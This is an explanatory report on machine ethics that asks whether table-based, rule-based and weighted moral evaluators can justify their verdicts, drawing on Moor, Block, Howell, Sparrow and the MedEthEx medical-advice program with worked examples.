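# Can machine moral evaluators justify their verdicts? Tables, rules and weighted scores in machine ethics

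## What it takes to justify a moral verdict

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy. Its researchers study how machines should behave toward people, and try to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act or give advice. (The older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with computers.) Since the 2000s, machine ethics researchers have written programs that advise doctors when a patient refuses treatment, veto a weapon's use of force, or steer a robot between a person and a hazard. More recent work deals with language models and systems that learn from rewards.

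Most of these programs are built around a moral evaluator, any system that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict. A verdict is a judgment that an action is right, wrong, permitted, required or preferable to another. Researchers disagree about whether a moral evaluator can justify its verdicts or only reproduces verdicts that people supplied.

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would probably spare him some complications, though not severe ones, and he understands the risk. The doctor can accept his decision or try to change his mind. The Andersons report that medical ethicists would accept it, so the verdict is that the doctor should not press him again.

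People who ask "why?" about that verdict may want different things. If a program gave the advice, its programmer may want to know which rule or number produced it, and "Rule 7 applied" would be a good answer. That answer would be useless to the patient's daughter, who wants to hear the reasons for leaving her father alone. An inspector may wonder whether the doctor stopped because of the man's convictions or because her shift was ending. A colleague who knows all of this may still ask why a settled conviction should count for more than an avoidable illness.

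### Tables, rules and weighted scores

A table-based evaluator stores a verdict for each possible case and looks it up. A rule-based evaluator derives its verdict from explicit general conditions. A weighted evaluator assigns numbers to morally relevant features, combines them and compares the totals. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a weighted evaluator in a robot from Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Lab. The robot simulates each available action and scores the outcome on how close people come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger and how close it gets to its goal. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum.

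All three designs can give the same answers. An invented, simplified version of the doctor's problem has only two yes-or-no facts: whether the refusal is free and informed, and whether going without treatment is likely to harm the patient. The table-based evaluator stores the four verdicts below. The rule-based one gives the verdict "press the patient again" only if harm is likely and the refusal is not free and informed. The weighted one adds one point for likely harm, subtracts one for a free and informed refusal, and gives that verdict only if the total is above zero.

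| Refusal free and informed? | Harm likely? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | accept |
| yes | no | 0 − 1 = −1 | accept |
| no | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | press |
| no | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | accept |

These evaluators are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdict on every case in their domain, however they reach it. Formally, evaluators *f* and *g* with a common domain *D* are extensionally equivalent when *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

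We can also learn little about the weights from the verdicts in the miniature. Suppose a second weighted evaluator subtracts fifty points for a free and informed refusal instead of one. It gives the same verdicts as the original on all four cases. Now suppose the domain also includes cases where harm scores 2 because the patient is likely to die. If such a patient makes a free and informed refusal, the original evaluator gets 2 − 1 = 1 and its verdict is "press", while the second gets 2 − 50 = −48 and its verdict is "accept". The two evaluators weighted consent very differently from the start, but nobody could have discovered this from the four original verdicts.

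### Explanation and justification

Explaining a verdict means saying what produced it, while justifying it means giving reasons in its favor. A program can come with a flawless explanation for a verdict that no good reason supports. One example comes from a system that its builders were trying to make ethical.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that can switch on the lights and start an evacuation. It is dark and the house is on fire. The program applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. The developers had given "lights on" a value of −1, since lighting uses up resources, and "people are safe" a value of 10, so the total for evacuating with the lights on is well above zero.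 But people can only see to leave if the lights are on. The program therefore classed the evacuation as impermissible, because a bad consequence, having the lights on, was the means to a good one, people being safe.

Every step of that is open to inspection. Dennis and Fisher use the case to warn against relying on stakeholders to approve a set of rules, because many people would have read these rules and missed the consequence. The developers could not at first agree on how to fix them. They now lean towards treating resource use as a further effect of the lights being on, which takes it out of the chain that leads to safety.

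A system can also reach a good verdict with almost no explanation for it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". They add that people hold machines to a higher standard of justification. If a host serves a vegan lunch and says she thought it was the right thing to do, most guests will accept that answer, but they would be less ready to accept it from an artificial agent.

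Writers on machine ethics often use "justify" in both senses. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher ask for "scrutability", arguing that people will accept an unexplained detour from a satnav but not an unexplained breach of their privacy. They list several forms it can take: design documents that set out the robot's rules, an account extracted from the robot after a decision, and a recording from which investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. All of these are worth having, but the smart home's verdict would have been no better with them.

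### Four demands

This report therefore splits "justify" into the four demands below. They are a working standard for comparing systems, and the field has not agreed on them.

Tracing requires being able to show which inputs, rules or weights produced the verdict. The programmer wanted this, and the smart home meets the requirement.

Support requires that there be good normative reasons for the verdict, whether or not the system used them. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, someone is deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is a reason to donate, but the doctors' average height of 179 cm is not. In the antibiotic case, the patient's understanding and the depth of his convictions count in favour of leaving him alone. The complications count against it, but they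 are mild.

Basing requires that the system reached the verdict because of those reasons. Epistemologists similarly distinguish having good reasons for a belief (propositional justification) from believing it for those reasons (doxastic justification). Suppose the doctor has read the patient's notes, so she has every reason to accept his refusal, but she stops because her shift ends in five minutes. The verdict has support and she has the reasons, but she did not act on them, and she would probably have stopped just as readily with a different patient at the same hour. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar point about the donor, who gets things right if he gives because people are dying, but not if he gives because it makes him look good.

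*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar but not identical distinction. An action is internally justified if the normative reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the normative reasons that actually exist do. If an interpreter garbled the doctor's warning, the patient's chart might record an informed refusal even though he never understood the risk. A doctor who relied on the chart would have internal but not external justification for accepting the refusal. The demand for support concerns external justification. Internal justification does not guarantee basing, since the doctor at the end of her shift also had the reasons but did not base her verdict on them.

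One way to test whether a machine bases its verdict on a fact is to change the fact and see whether the verdict changes. For example, if the refusal were not informed, would the program still advise the doctor to accept it? All three evaluators in the miniature pass this test, including the table, and the test can't distinguish them because extensionally equivalent evaluators must respond alike to every change inside their domain. Either looking up an answer is enough for basing, which would be a surprising result, or good verdicts alone can't establish basing, and one has to examine how the system gets from the fact to the verdict or try it on cases outside its domain.

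The last demand, answering challenges, is that the system can defend or revise the rule, weight or reason when someone questions it. The sceptical colleague was asking for this. Repeating the rule does not meet the demand, and neither does dropping the rule as soon as anybody objects. But a nurse who leaves the patient in peace because he has made up his mind may be unable to answer a clever objector, and it would be harsh to conclude that she had no justification. Failing to meet this demand seems to matter less for a single verdict than for a system that people want to rely on in cases its designers never considered.

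### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the field describes its ambitions in terms that the philosopher James Moor introduced in 2006 and restated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a computerized watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that warns of a collision or a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will, and normal adult humans are the main example. Moor advises aiming for explicit agents.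 He allows that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Moor's readers disagree about whether an explicit agent must be able to justify its choices. Dennis and Fisher say that his scheme requires it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the ability to justify judgments under full agents, and criticizes Moor for never defining a moral agent. Winfield, in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, counts one of his own robots as an explicit agent but says it cannot justify its decisions after the fact.

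Moor's 2007 wording partly supports each of them. His description of explicit agents doesn't require them to justify anything, and he says that full agents can "in many cases" provide some justification for their judgments. But to test an explicit robot's competence, he proposes comparing its decisions with human ones or asking it for its justifications, and he thinks the justifications would be better evidence because people disagree so much about ethics. In a later version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor writes that full agents make judgments "like explicit ethical agents" and puts the remark about justification in a parenthesis, which leaves it unclear whether explicit agents can also justify their judgments. The clear difference between the two kinds is consciousness and the other features he attributes to full agents.

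Moor does require something closer to basing from explicit agents, which act from ethics and not merely according to it. In his 2007 version, an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, a condition that a big enough table could meet. His 2009 version drops the "as if". His test also has a weakness, because he wants the robot to give persuasive justifications, and a system might produce a persuasive argument that played no part in its verdict. Language models have made this worry much more pressing.

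### Can a machine justify its acts at all?

The Andersons argue that a machine can justify its verdicts if it represents its principles explicitly. In their view, a machine that gives correct verdicts but has no principle to appeal to lacks something essential to being an ethical agent. They compare this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting merely in accordance with duty. Principles that people find reasonable also make the machine transparent to those who have to live with it, and guide it in unforeseen situations. To the objection that machines have no free will or intentions, the Andersons reply that these are needed to be held responsible for an act, but not to do the right thing and justify it. For that, the machine has to act correctly and be able to cite an acceptable principle that it is following.

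An objection to this is that a machine only returns what its makers put in. Every table entry, rule and weight came from a person, or from data that a person chose, so a machine that cites its principle is passing on somebody else's justification. Winfield comes close to this view when he says that hard-coded rules compel his robot's decisions and calls the robot an "ethical zombie". Dennis and Fisher (2024) read Moor as saying that full moral agents can decide their own criteria of right and wrong. They conclude that, because explicitly ethical systems cannot do this, the developer or deployer has to make sure that the reasoning is ethical.

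If the objection is about where a machine's principles come from, it applies to people too. They get most of their principles from parents and teachers, and nobody infers that they can't justify what they do. Makers also don't know in advance everything they have put into a program. Chess programs beat their programmers, and the Andersons believe that the medical rule their program learned from cases had never been stated before, though it was implicit in the ethicists' verdicts.

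The comparison with chess is limited, however, because chess has a fixed standard of success, checkmate, which programmers can supply without controversy, while in ethics the standard itself is often in dispute. A program that cites a rule about informed refusals has met the demand for tracing, and if the rule is a good one, its verdict also has support. But the colleague asked why an informed refusal should outweigh an avoidable illness, and a program that has only the rule can only cite it again.

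## A complete table of moral answers

A table-based evaluator has no rule to cite, so it is a good test of whether correct verdicts are enough. Nobody has built a complete table of moral answers, and nobody could build one for any realistic domain. But philosophers have argued for decades about similar imaginary machines, including one that holds conversations.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block disputed the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He described a machine that can do this but, he argued, has no intelligence.

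People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and the vocabulary is finite, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large and clever team listing every one in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

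Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is a brilliant player. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system. He doesn't require the system to work as people do, and would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information differently from us.

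On Block's view, the complaint that a machine only returns what its makers put in is fair against a lookup table but not against machines in general. If his lookup-table machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own.

However, a device without intelligence can still provide justification. A thermometer reading, for example, can be a good reason to call a doctor. The moral version of the machine therefore needs its own argument.

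### The moral version

To build the table, the compilers describe every case by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is an adult and whether he is in pain. Each combination of answers gets a row with a verdict, so *n* features require 2ⁿ rows. The small table about the doctor had two features and four rows. Twenty features give 1,048,576 rows, and fifty give about 1.1 quadrillion. A panel that settled one row a minute, day and night, would finish the twenty-feature table in two years and the fifty-feature table in about 2.1 billion years.

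Block's machine has a much worse problem with size. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. The same goes for the claim that justifying a verdict is nothing more than returning the right one. The puzzle doesn't depend on size, because it already arises for the doctor's four-row table.

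Size does affect how the table gets filled. Nobody can think about each of 1.1 quadrillion cases, so the compilers would have to fill in most of the answers by applying a rule or by choosing at random. If they used a rule, those entries would record what the rule implies. Twenty features allow 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ different tables of "right" and "wrong", a number with 315,653 digits, and the lookup works equally well with all of them.

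A table also lets its compilers treat similar cases in completely different ways, which many people would find tempting. In *The Morality Machine*, Badger describes a classroom game in which his students ranked their moral principles and then had to apply the ranking to hard cases. Their most common demand was to rewrite the ranking for each case according to how they felt about it. Badger refused because he thought they were asking for permission to be inconsistent.

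### A column of reasons

Suppose the compilers add a column of justifications to the doctor's table.

| Refusal free and informed? | Harm likely? | Verdict | Stored reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | accept | He understands the risk, and it is his body. |
| yes | no | accept | He has decided, and little is at stake. |
| no | yes | press | He could come to harm through a choice he doesn't understand. |
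| no | no | accept | Pressing him would cause distress for no benefit. |

A relative who asks "why?" now gets a decent answer, but the printed reason plays no part in producing the verdict. The machine finds a row and prints what is in it. If someone swapped the reasons in the first and third rows, the machine would still advise the doctor to accept an informed refusal, but it would print an argument for pressing the patient. Erasing the whole column of reasons wouldn't change the verdicts either.

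From outside, it is easy to miss that the machine's verdict and reason don't depend on each other. If we change the facts of the case, the machine goes to another row, and the verdict and the reason change together, just as they would if one depended on the other. We have to tamper with the machine to see their independence. Its builders could make the verdict depend on the reason by having the machine read the reason first and derive the verdict from it. But then it would need a general method for getting from reasons to verdicts, and it would no longer be a table-based evaluator.

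The table easily meets the demand for tracing, since an engineer can find the row behind a bad verdict and correct it. But the trace is of little use for justification, because a row number doesn't explain what was wrong with the verdict. Support depends entirely on how well the compilers chose the verdicts. If they chose well, there are good normative reasons for every one, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

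It is harder to judge whether the table bases its verdicts on reasons, because it passes the test of changing a fact to see whether the verdict changes. But in a table with twenty features, the machine uses all twenty answers in the same way, to locate an entry. If one feature is whether today is Tuesday, the machine uses that answer exactly as it uses the answer about the patient's consent. A person who compared rows could discover that changing the day never changes the verdict while changing the consent often does, but the machine never compares rows. The compilers took consent to be a reason and arranged the entries accordingly, but the lookup does not distinguish reasons from other features. This seems too little to count as basing a verdict on reasons. Anyone who thinks the right pattern of dependence is enough has to say that the table bases its verdicts on reasons just as much as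 a conscientious doctor does.

A bare table can't answer challenges, but it could be extended, like Block's machine, to store whole conversations, with a good reply to everything the skeptical colleague could type in an hour. Where his objection is sound, the machine would print a concession. Judged by the transcript alone, it would meet the demand. But it would still return the withdrawn verdict for the next patient with the same features, unless the compilers had foreseen the objection and linked the concession to later verdicts. Either way, the compilers did all the defending and revising before the conversation began.

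### Borrowing a justification from the compilers

Before pocket calculators, navigators looked up logarithms in printed tables. A navigator who read that the logarithm of 2 is 0.3010 was justified in using the number, even if she didn't know how to derive it, because mathematicians had calculated it. A doctor might say that she is justified in the same way when she relies on a moral table that careful people compiled.

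This is a good reply for the doctor, because if she has grounds for trusting the compilers, she has grounds for trusting the verdict. It treats the table like the two-way radio that Block also discusses, which emits sensible remarks because an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. But Block points out that this person hears the question, while the people who stocked his machine never do. Similarly, the compilers of a moral table considered a combination of features and never met the patient, so their justification covers him only if the features include everything about him that matters.

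Logarithms are also easier to check. The logarithm of 6 should equal the sum of the logarithms of 2 and 3. In a four-figure table, 0.3010 and 0.4771 add up to 0.7781, which differs from the printed 0.7782 only because of rounding. A misprint would soon show up. Moral verdicts have no agreed law connecting them in this way, and if the compilers knew one, they could provide the law and leave out most of the table. We can only compare some of the rows with the judgments of people we already trust, which is roughly how the Andersons tested their later program GenEth.

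### Google Morals

Even a doctor who has every reason to trust the table may be missing something. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about routes. He wants to know why relying on the app seems wrong to many people, himself included, when relying on the map seems fine. He assumes for the sake of argument that moral truths are objective and that some people know a lot of them, so he can't explain the difference by calling ethics a matter of opinion.

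Howell uses "deference" to mean forming a belief, and continuing to hold it, because somebody else believes it. A person who asks for advice and then sees the reasons for herself is no longer deferring. Some kinds of deference bother him less than others. If I defer to a biologist about whether fish feel pain, and so conclude that I shouldn't catch them, I am relying on her for a fact about fish. Asking a priest how my own values apply to a hard case is somewhat more troubling. Asking someone else what to value is the most troubling.

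One explanation is that the person who defers has moral knowledge without moral understanding. Howell takes this from the philosopher Alison Hills, who analyzes understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason, identify the reason from the conclusion, and do both in a similar case where the details differ. Someone who has only looked up the answer may lack all six abilities. A person who learns from an app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason may have no idea what to think about animals that have no concept of themselves.

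A table with a column of reasons can imitate some of these abilities, since it can give a reason for any verdict it holds, but it has no verdict or reason for a similar case outside its domain. The reasons could be far more useful to the user than to the machine. A doctor who reads that a refusal counts because the patient understands the risk can apply that reason to a patient the table doesn't cover. Howell doubts Hills's view that understanding can't come from deference, and points out that we all start our moral lives by deferring to our elders.

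Howell also doubts that missing understanding is the whole problem. His character Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether pointless pain is bad and reasons flawlessly from the answer. Another character, Ursula, is very bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel has more of Hills's abilities, yet most of us would think Ursula the better person. Howell concludes that deference leaves a belief disconnected from the believer's character. An app can tell me that suffering is bad without making me care about it, and a belief I looked up may not fit with my other beliefs.

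This is a criticism of people who defer, but Howell does not say that deferring is wrong. In an emergency it may be the only sensible option, and he thinks that sociopaths should often defer and small children must. He says that even an ordinary person should almost always defer if she could otherwise learn a moral truth only with great difficulty or not at all, because she might do something impermissible if she didn't. Sreenivasan notes in *A plea for moral deference* that critics have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", but rejects their assumption that something is wrong with it.

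The best case for deference is that it can protect the people our decisions affect. Another of Howell's characters, Gary, distrusts his own moral intuitions and fears that studying ethics would only make him confident and wrong, so he looks everything up. If his source is more reliable than he is, this makes other people safer, because they would bear the risk of his mistakes if he worked everything out for himself. We may still wish that Gary were a different sort of person, but that gives us little reason to object to the table, since we don't expect a table to have good character.

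Rice University's *‘A natural fit’* reports that Howell now sees the app as a sign of real problems to come with AI.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers do think it matters what the machine itself lacks. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that rules can't capture moral judgment. A complete table would avoid this objection because it has no rules. The other objection applies even to a weapon whose decisions are as good as a human soldier's.

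Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers who obey the laws of war. One is a racist who enlists because the enemy belongs to an ethnic group he hates, and he kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by the moral reasons for and against killing. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though neither does anything a good soldier wouldn't do. Purves and colleagues infer that we want those who make life-and-death decisions to act for the right reasons. But acting for a reason requires some mental attitude, such as a desire, or a belief that a certain fact counts in favor of the action. The machines they have in mind are skilled in one narrow domain and have no such attitudes. These machines therefore can't act for the right reasons, which gives us a strong reason not to let them make life-and-death decisions.

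Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, takes Purves and colleagues to conclude that deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, and rejects their argument as unsound. Purves and colleagues do allow that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They think the objection would still count for something in that case, but that it doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because a landmine doesn't choose whom to kill.

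*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers fall short of the ideal. It defends choosing a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons over troops who will only probably act for the right ones. This deals well with the racist, because his hatred is what disturbs us and the machine has none. It is less convincing about the sociopath, who troubles us because he lacks something that the machine also lacks. Perhaps we are uneasy about him only because we doubt that he will keep behaving well. If so, a guarantee of his behavior should remove the unease. Purves and colleagues would expect some of it to remain, so the argument depends on whether the reader shares that reaction.

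A defender of the table can reply that people also act from habit. An experienced nurse may stop pressing a patient without thinking about autonomy and still have a reason for stopping. The example shows that acting for a reason doesn't require deliberating at the time, but it is weaker as a defence of the table. The nurse acquired her habit partly by noticing what upset her patients, and she will break it if this patient looks confused about what he is refusing. The table's answer depends on confusion only if the compilers made confusion one of its features.

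### Sparrow on moral authority

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on Raimond Gaita to argue that the problem lies in the nature of ethics. Sparrow describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, though he sees nothing shallow in using an app to work out compound interest or letting a good mechanic decide what to do about a car.

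Sparrow argues that anybody could in principle work out a mortgage or diagnose an engine for somebody else, but the decision about the father is essentially Adam's. If it turns out badly, the remorse will also be Adam's, however good the advice was. Sparrow also thinks that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Words that are profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice can be banal on a tea towel. He thinks a machine has no moral authority because it hasn't lived a life, so it can advise us only as a book can. Nor, in his view, can it make moral decisions, because we can't make sense of the idea of a machine feeling remorse. Those decisions belong to its designers and users.

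A complete moral table is a sort of book, so Sparrow's comparison fits it exactly, but a book can still be right. Sparrow accepts that moral questions have better and worse answers and that Adam can't make a choice correct by approving of it. A stranger with no moral authority could point out that the doctors had misread the father's scan, or that Adam was giving no weight to the three other patients, and these would still be reasons. We may use moral authority to decide whom to listen to, but it doesn't determine whether a verdict has support.

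Sparrow answers that we can't calculate a source's reliability in ethics as we can for a mechanic. Howell disagrees. He thinks someone who judges well about one range of questions can use them to check an adviser, and then trust the adviser about others. That is plausible when the new questions resemble the old ones, but checking only an app's advice on returning lost wallets would give us little reason to trust it about Adam's father.

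### Would reliable verdicts be enough?

Someone who only wants a machine to behave well may not care how it reaches its verdicts, and in a small, stable domain this seems right. We don't ask a smoke alarm to act for the right reasons, and Gary's neighbors don't much care how he reaches his decisions. If a device has twelve relevant features, a committee can read all 4,096 rows of its table before anyone uses it. Nobody can inspect a doctor's mind that thoroughly. The table could also meet Sparrow's concern if the people who approved the rows accepted responsibility for them.

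The case is weaker for machines with wider tasks. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgments. Even if that claim is too strong, a table is reliable only when its features cover everything relevant. Suppose a hospital discovers that one of its interpreters has been garbling the doctors' warnings, and the table has no feature for this. Adding one to a fifty-feature table would create another 1.1 quadrillion rows, all of them blank. A doctor who had accepted informed refusals *because* the patients understood the risk would know immediately which patients to see again.

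## MedEthEx: the same medical verdicts from a table, a rule and a weighted score

A table with fifty features would be too large for anyone to fill in, but the medical program MedEthEx deals with so few cases that they all fit on a page. We can therefore compare the verdicts of a table, a rule and a weighted score on every case.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents MedEthEx as a program that advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, and the patient refuses it. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept his decision as final.

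The team had started with a simpler program, Jeremy, which did the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Its user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers and added up the products, so a very pleasant outcome (2) that was somewhat likely (0.5) added one point. But the team accepted the standard objection that this kind of utilitarianism would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

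They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and the team worried that people would use this freedom to rationalize whatever they felt like doing. They built MedEthEx to learn a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists agree. They based this approach on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they are consistent with each other.

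### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx uses three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (here, improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. It scores each action on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). If a patient will probably suffer severe harm without treatment, accepting his refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again to change his mind scores +2. Scores for beneficence follow the same pattern.

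Autonomy has only three possible scores, because the health worker never forces treatment on anyone. Trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if she believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if she believes it isn't.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* notes that users of W.D., an earlier program by the same team, had to choose such numbers themselves. MedEthEx instead asks users questions about each duty, arranged in a kind of flow chart where each answer leads to another question or to a score. The team drew up these charts using ethicists' knowledge.

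MedEthEx was trained on four patients. One is the religious man who refuses an antibiotic, but in this version he will probably die without it. The verdict is to accept his refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. Another man has a virus that will run its course. He refuses a drug that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it too because so little is at stake.

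The doctor should try again with the other two patients. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer. A man with a large noncancerous growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery that could transform his life. His doctor thinks he is depressed and has resigned himself to being an outcast.

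### Learning a rule from four patients

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general if-then clauses that fit a set of examples. It learns when one action "supersedes", or is ethically preferable to, another. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. Compared with trying again, accepting the religious patient's decision is 4 points worse on nonmaleficence, 4 worse on beneficence and 3 better on autonomy, or (−4, −4, 3). Accepting is the right verdict, so this is a positive example. Swapping the actions gives (4, 4, −3), a negative example. The program looks for clauses that cover every positive example and no negative one.

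It found the four clauses below. One action supersedes another if the differences between their scores meet all three conditions in at least one row.

| Patient behind the clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| religious belief | any | any | at least 3 |
| false rumors | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| denial of cancer | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
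| facial growth | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

The program builds each clause around one patient and widens it as far as it can without covering a negative example. The patient who heard rumors has the differences (0, −2, 2), but his clause extends to −3 on beneficence. It stops there because the case of the man with the facial growth supplies a negative example at −4. Anderson and colleagues admit that this widening can be "somewhat speculative". If a counterexample turns up, the program will change the clause. This is a limited way of answering a challenge, because an objector has to supply a case with an agreed verdict, and an argument alone has no effect.

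Under the rule, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

### Eighteen cases

The team counts 18 possible cases of this dilemma but doesn't list them in words. The coding below is an assumption based on their definitions of the scores, and the arithmetic in the rest of this section is this report's own. Let *n* be the harm at stake and *b* the benefit the patient would lose, each scored 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (severe harm or a significant loss). Let *f* be 1 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 0 if it isn't. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

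A rule-based evaluator gives the verdict "try again" if *f* = 0 and either *n* is at least 1 or *b* is 2. A weighted evaluator computes 2*n* + *b* − 5*f* and gives that verdict if the total is at least 2.

| *n* | *b* | Score if *f* = 0 | Verdict if *f* = 0 | Score if *f* = 1 | Verdict if *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | accept | −5 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | accept | −4 | accept |
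| 0 | 2 | 2 | try again | −3 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | try again | −3 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | try again | −2 | accept |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | try again | −1 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | try again | −1 | accept |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | try again | 0 | accept |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | try again | 1 | accept |

The rule and the score agree on all 18 cases, giving "try again" in seven and "accept" in eleven. A table can store the same 18 verdicts. The table, the rule and the score are extensionally equivalent to one another and to the four clauses that MedEthEx learned.

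Anderson and colleagues take it as support for their approach that four patients were enough to cover the other 14 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because simple comparisons with those four patients settle 16 of the 18 cases. For example, if the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal from the religious patient, who will die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, and that alone settles nine cases. The remaining two are refusals that aren't fully autonomous and that risk some harm or severe harm, but no loss of benefit. The program's verdict in both is to try again, which seems right.

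### Are linear weights too simple?

The team used logical clauses partly because they thought linear weights can't express how the duties are related. They are right about the simplest kind of weighted evaluator, even though the weighted score above seems to refute their claim.

Suppose a program multiplies each action's scores by fixed weights, adds them up and picks the action with the higher total. Let the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy be *H*, *B* and *A*. Compared with accepting, trying again gains 2*n* points on nonmaleficence and 2*b* on beneficence, and loses 2 + *f* on autonomy. It therefore wins when 2*nH* + 2*bB* is greater than (2 + *f*)*A*. Three of the cases are enough to show that no weights will work:

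- If nothing is at stake and the refusal isn't fully autonomous, the verdict is "accept", so *A* must be positive.
- If *n* = 1, *b* = 0 and *f* = 0, the verdict is "try again", so 2*H* must be greater than 2*A*. The harm weight has to exceed the autonomy weight.
- If *n* = 2, *b* = 0 and *f* = 1, the verdict is "accept", so 4*H* must be less than 3*A*. The harm weight has to be under three quarters of the autonomy weight.

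No positive value of *A* allows both. The cases of the religious patient and the man who denies his cancer create the same problem for the sum of *H* and *B*, so the problem doesn't depend on cases that the program filled in itself.

With weights of 1, ½ and 5, the score for trying again minus the score for accepting is 2*n* + *b* − 10 − 5*f*, which is negative in all 18 cases. But the program gets all 18 right if it uses a threshold and gives the verdict "try again" whenever this difference is at least −8. This is the same test as before, with 10 subtracted from both sides.

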